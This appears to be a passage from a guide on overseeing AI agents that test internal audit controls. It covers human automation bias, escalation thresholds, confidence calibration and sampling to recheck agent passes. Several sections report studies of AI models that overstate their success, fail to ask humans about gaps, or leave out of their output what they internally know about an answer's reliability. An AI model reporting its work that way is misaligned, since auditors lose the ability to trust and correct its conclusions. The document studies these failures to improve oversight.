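The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Another figure was correct, but only 21 percent of participants accepted it, and seeing that it was correct took specialist knowledge. In the payables test, a reviewer like these participants would probably notice a mistyped date but miss an approval from someone who lacked the authority to give it.

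This experiment does not prove that participants deferred to the AI. Everyone saw an AI suggestion, so there is no unaided group to compare them with, and some participants may not have understood the rules. The participants were also paid members of the public, not auditors.

Reviewers usually see the agent's answer before the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

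| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study had no group that saw no suggestions, so it's unclear how much of each gap comes from good suggestions helping and how much from bad ones misleading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice.

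Deadlines make reviewers more likely to defer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own independent estimate. They also moved towards inaccurate figures, though less strongly, and the effect increased when they were short of time. The supervisor who had 82 seconds for each control would be under the same kind of time pressure.

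### Whether trained people are less susceptible

Experiments with the public tend to find large effects. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt the reader towards a wrong answer, and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. People got more answers right when the assistant was accurate than when it was faulty, with an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.81, about the gap between getting 30 percent and 70 percent of the answers right. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after they had got an answer wrong.

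Professionals doing their own work may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in three studies that found it in experts doing realistic work. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

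A trial in real clinics supports this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the doctors had their own evidence from examining the patient, while an audit supervisor often has only the workpaper unless she opens the links.

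There is little field evidence from internal audit. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey in which 26 percent of respondents said that AI errors had reached the board or external audiences. Somebody presumably approved at least some of that material, but the figure doesn't show whether the errors got through because of a careless review or because there was no review.

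### Experiments with auditors

The best-known experiment with auditors found that they trusted AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked external auditors to judge a bank's allowance for bad loans, which the audit firm's own evidence suggested was too low. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

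An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 senior staff at the four largest audit firms, with an average of four years' experience, and that the possible overstatement of the bank's earnings was $28 million. When the bank had produced its figure by a structured method based on market data, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the contrary evidence came from human specialists, but only $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank had relied more on its own staff's judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference.

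The evidence for a contrast between the two situations is fragile. The interaction between the source and the bank's method was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded 29 people who had failed a question about the case. Just 4 percent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week might respond differently.

In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford found that auditors relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on one that stays fixed. The preference was much stronger when the estimate was uncertain, and a second experiment with business graduates gave a similar result (Gies College of Business, 2025). This suggests that describing an agent as able to learn may lead reviewers to trust it more in ambiguous cases, where they should be most careful. The finding doesn't show that auditors trusted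 either algorithm too much, because it concerns only which one they preferred.

Wang also cites a study in which auditors who felt that others doubted their digital skills discounted advice that relied on AI, and another in which people showed automation bias towards evidence from a blockchain. Expertise may also make people resist advice in general. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 experts relied less on an algorithm's advice than 301 lay people did, but the experts heavily discounted any advice they received.

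Auditors who are sceptical of AI can still wrongly pass a control. In the bank experiment, the AI disagreed with management, and auditors who discounted it ended up closer to management's figure. The same thing could happen in payables if an agent reports an exception, a manager explains it away with a tidy spreadsheet, and a supervisor finds the spreadsheet more convincing than the agent. If the supervisor also accepts the agent's passes without much checking, automation bias and algorithm aversion both lead her to conclude that a broken control works.

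No one has yet tested whether auditors accept passes too easily. The closest planned work is a proposal by Holmstrom and Peters, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement on a later task, and they have designed two experiments to test this.

### What might help, and what it costs

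The time estimates below are for the invented team's 200 controls and are only illustrative.

Asking a reviewer to form her own view before she sees the agent's answer has some of the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Reviewers therefore needn't lose a tool's benefits by consulting it second. The remedy is only partial, because the pathology participants had independent estimates and still moved towards the AI's figure.

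If the supervisor judged five tickets per control before seeing the agent's results, at four minutes per ticket, all 200 controls would take her about 67 hours. The team could cut this to about 17 hours by doing it for only 50 controls. Writing down her answers matters because a hurried reviewer who sees that the agent passed a control can otherwise persuade herself that she would have passed it too.

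Planting known errors gives reviewers something to find and shows how many they miss. Airport security uses a version of this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Several other attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed.

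Feedback also seems to help people who check AI answers. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and were told immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, but Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to their most accurate participants and found no meaningful effect, so feedback may account for most of the improvement. Auditors seldom learn whether an approval was right, and planting errors is one of the few ways to give them that feedback.

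An audit team would have to choose the planted errors carefully, because its reviewers might catch four in five mistyped dates and still miss most approvals by people without the authority to give them. Ten realistic altered workpapers might take ten hours to prepare, and the team must keep them out of the real audit file. Ten is also too few to measure the catch rate precisely, since a reviewer who catches eight could have a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. A fallible reviewer also affects how large a sample the team needs.

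Requiring a reviewer to cite evidence could backfire if the rule applies only when she disagrees. Beck and colleagues' participants let more errors through when rejecting a figure took extra work, and a supervisor who must justify in writing each pass she overturns has the same incentive to approve. A fairer rule would require evidence for approvals too. It might require her to name one fact from the original record that the agent's summary omits, such as who else received the email, because she could copy anything else from the workpaper. Doing this for three items per control, at two minutes each, would take 20 hours a year. Applying the rule to both decisions seems sensible, but it hasn't been tested directly.

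The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. A new reviewer hasn't grown used to seeing the agent succeed, and rotation would even out individual attitudes. That could matter, because Beck and colleagues found that participants with less favourable views of AI were more accurate and let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures. But each change of reviewer loses knowledge of the payables department and of the agent's habits, and the radiologists' results suggest that experience is worth keeping. Swapping a few files between two experienced supervisors would require little relearning, whereas moving every reviewer each quarter could require weeks of it, and there is no experimental evidence that doing so finds more errors.

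Limiting the number of controls per reviewer allows more time for each one but doesn't guarantee attention. Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit on each puzzle generally lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the assistant with or without the limit. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Participants also spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, so a manager couldn't tell from the timings whether anyone had noticed a problem. At half an hour per control, a supervisor could review about 15 a day and would need around 13 working days for all 200. This is the most expensive of these remedies, but the others seem unlikely to work if the supervisor has only 82 seconds per control.

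Training is the cheapest way to try to reduce reviewers' deference to automated results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93 percent of people who received a warning later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6 percent of those who did not. However, noticing some errors is easier than correcting each one, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. An hour of training on the agent's actual mistakes is probably worthwhile, but it doesn't justify reducing the team's checks.

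With 50 hours available, a team would probably do best to form independent views on a subset of controls and plant a few realistic errors. In the example, the two together would take less than 30 hours. They would also give the chief audit executive some evidence of how well her reviewers perform, which she needs in order to judge how far she can rely on the word "reviewed" in an audit file.

### What the FRC and the EU AI Act say about automation bias

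ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) quotes Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board of ICAEW, a UK-based professional body for accountants. He welcomed the guidance's mention of automation bias but was disappointed to find it "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35", which he said "seems tiny" compared with the detail on process and compliance. He was concerned about what will happen to auditors' professional judgement in the long term.

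Clark's count is slightly unfair. The FRC mentions automation bias in five places, including its pages on review and on oversight, and one of its two worked examples. His complaint about substance is stronger, because in these passages the FRC mostly tells auditors to be aware of the bias. On page 35 it recommends training in "strategies for avoiding it" but doesn't name any.

The FRC does recommend useful strategies under other headings, such as having the reviewer form an independent view. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor must also read the minutes. The FRC adds that a firm may need stricter rules for a tool if reviewers may not reliably identify its errors, which implies that human review can fail. But the guidance gives no figures for how often that happens, and it doesn't mention planted errors or limits on a reviewer's workload.

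One of the FRC's suggestions could even make the bias worse. It proposes that tools explain how they reached an output, for instance by showing their chain of reasoning with references, so that auditors don't misread it. The references should help if they are easy to check, but the experiments with doctors suggest that the reasoning may mainly persuade auditors to accept the output.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Like most of the FRC's passages, this last requirement concerns awareness. It sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must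 catch errors and doesn't require anyone to measure the rate.

Testing a payables control almost certainly falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, but not internal audit or financial controls. An agent is examining a procedure when it checks whether a manager approved access before an administrator granted it.

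The agent could become a high-risk system if the company used its results to judge people, because the list of high-risk systems includes those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the agent scored each payables manager on how carefully he approved requests, and the company meant to use those scores in his appraisal, it would need legal advice on whether the agent was now high-risk. An internal audit team might start doing this without noticing, since a list of exceptions sorted by approver is close to a ranking of managers.

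## When an agent must hand a decision to a person

A supervisor with time to check only 50 controls properly has to choose which 50. The agent can help by stopping to ask for a decision whenever a case is doubtful. An escalation threshold is the rule for when it must stop. A good threshold would have made the payables agent show an auditor the "fine by me, go ahead" email before counting it as an approval, without also making it ask about every ticket with a typing error.

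### What can trigger an escalation

An agent can escalate because a fixed rule applies, because it reports low confidence, or because repeated runs or different models give different answers.

Fixed rules apply however confident the agent is. An audit team might require a person's decision on any sign of fraud, any missing evidence, and any exception on a key control (one whose failure no other control would make up for). Ordinary code can enforce some of these rules, for example by checking for blank approval fields, so that they don't depend on the language model. The rule on fraud is harder to enforce because the agent must first recognise the signs.

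The team can have the agent estimate the probability that each determination is right, and escalate to a person any determination that falls below a set minimum. It can also repeat the test or give the same evidence to other models, and escalate when the results differ.

The triggers would probably cope quite differently with these problems in the payables test:

| Problem | Fixed rule | Stated uncertainty | Disagreement |
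|---|---|---|---|
| The approval field is blank and the agent finds a vague email | Escalates | Escalates if the agent rates the email as doubtful | Escalates if another model rejects the email |
| The agent can't open a ticket | Escalates | May not escalate, if the agent ignores the gap | Escalates only if another run reports the gap |
| The manager approved access "same as Priya" | Escalates only if someone foresaw such wording | Escalates if the agent notices the ambiguity | Escalates if the models differ on what Priya had |
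| A connector turns 3 April into 4 March | Does not escalate | Does not escalate, because the date looks clear | Does not escalate, because every model gets the same date |

### When a review is worth its cost

A formula gives the level of doubt above which a review pays for itself. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's determination is right, *L* the loss from an unreviewed false pass, *c* the cost of a review, and *s* the share of errors the reviewer catches.

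Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L*. With one, the team pays *c* and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. The review is worth having when it saves more than it costs:

*s* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *s* × *L* shows that the agent should escalate when its doubt, 1 − *q*, exceeds the threshold *c* / (*s* × *L*).

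Suppose reviewing a control costs $150 and a false pass costs $20,000 on average. If the reviewer catches every error, the agent should escalate whenever it estimates more than a 0.75 percent chance that a pass is wrong. If the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, that threshold rises to 1.25 percent.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a person who is always right (*s* = 1). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the losses that remain after a review, from the reviewer's errors and cases nobody can resolve. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, also measures the reliability of the agent and the reviewer together.

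Including *s*, the reviewer's catch rate, means that a weaker reviewer justifies fewer escalations. At 1 percent doubt, a perfect reviewer saves an expected $200 for $150, but one who catches 60 percent of errors saves only $120, so under the formula the agent should not ask her. The arithmetic is correct, since there is little point in paying for a check that often fails, but it would be a poor way to run an audit team. With Beck and colleagues' catch rates of 82 percent for misspelt numbers and 31 percent for broken rules, the agent would escalate at about 0.9 percent doubt for a misspelt number and 2.4 percent for a broken rule. It would therefore ask about a possible typing error more readily than about an approver's authority.

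A better response to a low *s* is to raise it, for example with a more skilled reviewer. If she costs $240 and catches 95 percent of the errors that reach her instead of 60 percent, the threshold is almost the same, at 1.26 percent. The formula also does not account for reviewers who overturn correct passes, which the financial document paper lists among the things a team should measure.

*L* is the hardest figure to estimate. Most false passes cost nothing, while a few are very expensive, so an average of $20,000 could mean a 1 percent chance that a false supplier takes $2 million. A company that has never had such a fraud can't tell from its own records whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Some of the loss isn't money at all, such as the audit committee's confidence in the next report. The threshold depends heavily on this guess:

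| Loss from a false pass | Threshold if the reviewer catches all errors | Threshold if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| $20,000 | 0.75% | 1.25% |
| $200,000 | 0.075% | 0.125% |

The formula may therefore be more useful in reverse, to work out the loss a team's threshold implies. If a review costs $150 and has a 60 percent catch rate, a team that lets the agent proceed alone at up to 5 percent doubt is treating a false pass as a loss of no more than $5,000. The chief audit executive can ask whether she would defend that figure to the audit committee.

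### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The formula needs *q*, and an agent's stated confidence is a good estimate of *q* only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match results. For example, a calibrated agent is right in 95 percent of the determinations it makes with 95 percent confidence.

Language models tend to be too confident, though not on every task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one set, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. On the hardest version, they estimated 34.2 percent, but the true chance was 9.6 percent. Reasoning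 models did much better than chat models across the whole set, with average confidence of 53.5 percent and an average score of 54.2. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25 percent would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than this baseline of guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, did worst at 0.367, so an upgrade can make calibration worse.

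The figures for agents on long tasks are more worrying. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
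| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the ways of asking, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher. Only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30 percent. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as they worked, but by about as much in successes as in failures, so a drop in confidence would be a poor trigger for handing a decision to a person. These tasks were much harder than matching an approval to a date. If the pattern in Michael and colleagues' results holds for audit, an agent may be too cautious about plain tickets and too sure about ambiguous emails.

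An agent's confidence ratings can be useful even if they are too high, as long as they are lower when the agent is wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 unsolved geometry problems that the model had rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

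Conversely, an agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which conclusions to escalate. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its average accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers the same score. If the invented agent stated its overall accuracy of 93 percent for every control, a minimum confidence of 98.75 percent would send all 200 controls to a person, and a minimum of 90 percent would send none.

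A team can correct an agent's overconfidence by running it on old controls with known answers and measuring how often it is right at each confidence level it states. Kaddour and colleagues found that such a statistical correction almost removed GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error. But the correction can't help an agent rank its right answers above its wrong ones, and GPT-5.2-Codex's ranking was barely better than chance. Very low error rates are also hard to verify, because a team would have to check about 400 of the agent's passes and find no errors to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.75 percent.

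*VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in US company filings and sends uncertain cases to a person. In a test on 310 filings, it handled 258 itself and sent 52 for review. It was wrong on five of the 258 (1.94 percent) and right about all 182 that it cleared. Even so, the true error rate among cleared filings could be as high as about 1.6 percent, which is above the 1.25 percent threshold. The system did not meet the developers' statistical standard for deployment, so they did not certify it.

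### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent can have good reason to doubt its conclusion and still not ask a person. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no answer, rested on a false premise or left out essential information. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24 percent worse at this on average.

A model may contain information about the reliability of its answer that its output doesn't show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, almost entirely separate from the confidence they express. An audit team that rents a commercial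 model usually can't read these internal signals.

The experiment most like an audit agent's situation is Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. An auditor has the same problem when a policy requires "prompt" approval. These are the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each:

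| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

An agent had to fill every gap to solve a task, which exaggerates the fall in the success rate. Still, even the best agent failed to ask about nearly four in ten gaps. Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude had the instructions but no access to the data, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. An auditor who invites the agent's questions before the payables test starts would therefore hear few of the important ones.

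Models also differ in how uncertain a prediction must be before they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in that type of case, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimate exceeded 100 percent. Model size didn't predict the threshold, so a vendor that swaps one model for another could greatly increase escalations or nearly eliminate them, even if the company changes no settings.

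Clear instructions help an agent decide when to escalate. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100 percent, but this fell to about 84 percent when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, which an agent reading an ambiguous email would not have.

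### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement between models can catch some errors that stated confidence misses. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that a model's own uncertainty doesn't flag the errors it makes confidently, and that a low probability assigned to the answer by a second model is a better warning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that two small models often repeated their own wrong answers from run to run, but didn't often give the same wrong answers as each other. Running the payables agent five times would therefore reveal mostly random errors, while a model from another developer would be more likely to expose a misreading.

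A workpaper's tidy format is almost no evidence that its conclusion is correct. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), disagreement between models of different origins scored 0.70 to 0.80 as a signal of error. Checking that the output had the required format scored 0.50, which made it useless for the leading models.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, since models often share errors, as Kohli's panel did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that models within a group disagree less as they get larger. They argue that disagreement can't reveal errors caused by a limit the models all share. Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed in 87 percent of cases when predicting, before any work began, whether a task would succeed,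 but only 13 percent of those agreements were right. Most audited controls work, so models that agree on a pass would be right far more often, but they could still agree to pass a control that doesn't work. A team should escalate when models disagree, but shouldn't drop a fixed rule because they agree.

### The FRC's contract-review example

The FRC describes a hypothetical external audit firm with a tool that chooses which customer contracts its auditors will test. The tool looks for contracts where the company is more likely to have recorded revenue wrongly. A language model first extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some are clear, such as a refund clause, while others require judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. The model evaluates these in a separate step. A calculator then scores each contract, and those above a set score become the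 sample.

The prompts instruct the model to request human judgement if it isn't confident how to apply the criteria when extracting or evaluating a passage. The firm gives its auditors written criteria for answering these requests. Before releasing the tool, the firm tests whether it escalates some deliberately ambiguous cases. Nobody reviews each contract's classification. The auditor checks only that the overall result fits her understanding of the company, and watches during later testing for signs that the tool misclassified contracts.

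Much of this would suit an internal audit team. The team could write 20 test access requests with approvals like "same as Priya" and count how many the agent hands to a person. Written criteria would also help auditors answer the same question the same way.

Skipping individual review is harder to justify for the payables control than in the FRC's example. The FRC's tool is used to choose where people will look next, and the firm may have other procedures that cover the same revenue. A pass on the payables control ends the work, and no later step is designed to catch a wrong one. A team that wanted to accept such passes without review would need much stronger test results than the firm in the example, though the FRC sets no minimum result for either case.

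Ambiguous cases also test only whether the tool detects visible ambiguity. An email that reads like a plain approval but belongs to a thread about another employee is a harder test. Elsewhere, the FRC recommends testing tools for known problems such as overconfidence, and a team should include cases like this email.

### Confident errors

The main weakness of any confidence threshold is that errors the agent reports with high confidence never reach a person. Suppose the invented agent states 99 percent confidence on 10 of its 12 false passes. A 98.75 percent minimum would send only the other two to a reviewer. A 99.5 percent minimum would send all 12, but also every sound pass on which the agent stated 99 percent confidence.

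A fixed rule about the type of evidence avoids this problem. If the agent must escalate every pass that relies on a substitute for the required record, it will escalate the one based on the manager's email even when it is 99 percent confident. Asking an agent to find faults, instead of asking whether the work is right, can also reduce overconfidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, it cut the share of overconfident estimates on failed tasks from 72 to 45 percent.

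*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) rejects thresholds and concludes that models should only propose evidence, with a person making every decision. It tested models on audits against IT-Grundschutz, a German security standard. The models were fairly modest, and the best scored 50.9 percent on F1, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, when matching a company's systems to the parts of the standard that apply to them. Having a person make every decision may be right for a few key controls, but for 20,000 attribute results it would remove most of the reason to use an agent. A team that keeps a threshold has to recheck some of the passes that the agent did not escalate.

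### More escalations than the staff can read

An agent can also fail by asking too often. On Trinh and colleagues' programming tasks, only 26 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering models an "Unknown" option can make them decline to answer more often. An audit agent still needs that option, but the team should check how often the agent chooses it in clear cases.

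Suppose the agent escalates 150 of its 200 controls, and the supervisor has 50 hours and needs half an hour for each, so she can review 100. If she tries to review all 150, she has 20 minutes for each and will probably catch fewer errors, which lowers the *s* that the threshold depends on. If she reviews them in the order they arrive, the 50 she doesn't reach are simply the last ones to arrive.

The reviewer would do better to start with the controls where a review is likely to save the most, and to record the rest as unreviewed. If the remaining 50 carry 3 percent doubt each and she catches 60 percent of errors, each review would save an expected $360 and cost $150, so reviewing all 50 would save an expected $10,500 after costs. The chief audit executive could use that figure to ask the board for more reviewer time, as long as she explains that it depends on a guess about *L*.

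The team can also make escalations quicker to answer. If three doubtful attributes depend on one email, the agent can ask a single question and attach the full thread. The agent could also consult a stronger model before it interrupts a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to do this, but the method also depends on good calibration, and the stronger model may make the same error as the agent.

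### Who sets the threshold, and what happens without an answer

The chief audit executive should set the threshold, because it determines which errors the function will accept without review, and she answers for the conclusions. *Internal Audit in the Age of Generative AI*, a guide by Nashir, Valkenburg and Djairam for the Dutch branches of the IIA and of ISACA, an association of IT auditors, recommends approvals, testing, access management and monitoring for any AI used in audits. A threshold needs all four of these controls. The audit committee should have a say in *L*, since it knows which errors it would least forgive.

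A supervisor should be able to make the threshold stricter for her own audit, but only the chief audit executive should be able to relax it. The tool owner can enter the new setting but shouldn't choose it, and neither should a tester with a deadline or the payables manager. The record of each change should include the date, the reason and the number of escalations before and after. When the team reruns cases after a model update, it should include the ambiguous ones. The FRC lists updates that materially alter a tool's performance among the reasons to certify the tool again.

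Sometimes nobody answers the agent's question. The FRC suggests that designers write rules for how a system responds to problems, including how it can "fail safely". If a question about a payables grant goes unanswered, the safe result is "not determined", as it was for the undocumented approval in a meeting. Even after three days without a reply, the agent shouldn't record a pass or an exception. It can continue with the other grants, but it shouldn't draft a conclusion on the control.

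If the question is still unanswered after a set number of days, it should go to the supervisor, and then to the chief audit executive. If it is still open when the report is due, the team should state in the report that it could not determine whether someone approved that access. The team shouldn't replace the grant with another from the list, because the grants that nobody can explain are the most likely to have lacked approval.

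## How to sample and recheck an agent's conclusions

Even a well-chosen escalation threshold leaves most of an agent's passes unread, including the ones it got wrong with high confidence. To estimate how many of those passes are false, someone has to retest a sample of them. A fairly small sample can rule out a high error rate, provided the team draws it from the right group and the person rechecking can recognise a mistake.

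### Sampling transactions and sampling determinations

The payables agent tested the control by sampling 25 of the year's 400 access grants. An auditor who samples 50 of the agent's 180 pass conclusions is testing the agent. The workpaper should state which sample it means, because "sample tested, no errors" could describe either one.

| | Sample of transactions | Sample of determinations |
|---|---|---|
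| Drawn from | The 400 access grants | The agent's 180 passes |
| Question | Did people perform the control all year? | Did the evidence support the agent's passes? |
| An error suggests | The control may have failed | The agent may have passed other broken controls |

The second sample is still necessary even if the agent tests all 400 grants, because an agent that misreads emails will misread them in a full test too.

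Reviewing only the 20 controls with reported exceptions can't replace checking the controls the agent passed. In the hypothetical year, that review would find the agent's two false exceptions, and the team might conclude that the agent is right 90 percent of the time and errs on the side of caution. But all 12 false passes are among the other 180 controls, and the review would have found the same thing if there had been no false passes or 100.

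The team should also sample whole controls rather than single attribute results if it wants to make a claim about controls. Among the passed controls, only one attribute result in 500 is wrong, but one control in 15 should not have passed.

### How to reperform a test

Reperformance means repeating a test from the original evidence without relying on the first result. For the payables control, an auditor takes the agent's 25 grants, opens the tickets, approvals and access logs herself, and decides whether each grant passes on each attribute before she looks at the agent's decisions. She uses the same 25 grants because a new sample might include a late approval that the first didn't, and she couldn't then tell whether a different result came from the agent's mistakes or from the change of sample. She also compares the list of 400 grants with the access system, since the agent may have worked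 from an incomplete list.

The reviewer shouldn't know in advance which controls the agent passed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) advises lawyers who use software to sort documents to shuffle the accepted and rejected ones together before an expert labels them, because knowing which pile a document came from influences even a well-motivated reviewer. An audit team could mix the 50 sampled passes with the 20 exceptions and hide the agent's results.

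At four minutes per ticket, reperforming a 25-grant test takes 100 minutes, and 50 such tests take about 83 hours.

### How many passes to recheck

Let *p* be the share of passes that are false. A pass drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the group is large, *n* passes drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The team wants a sample big enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the error rate were as high as *p*. For 95 percent confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of 5 percent or less:

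(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 5 percent, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 clean rechecks. For 1 percent, it gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate *p* gives quick approximations of 60 and 300.

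The formula can also be solved for the error rate. At 95 percent confidence, a clean sample of 25 rules out only error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3 percent. Auditors often test 25 transactions, and a team might recheck 25 conclusions out of habit, but an agent with one false pass in ten would still have about a 7 percent chance of producing a clean sample.

Confidence of 95 percent means that if the agent's true error rate were 5 percent or more, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the agent's error rate is below 5 percent.

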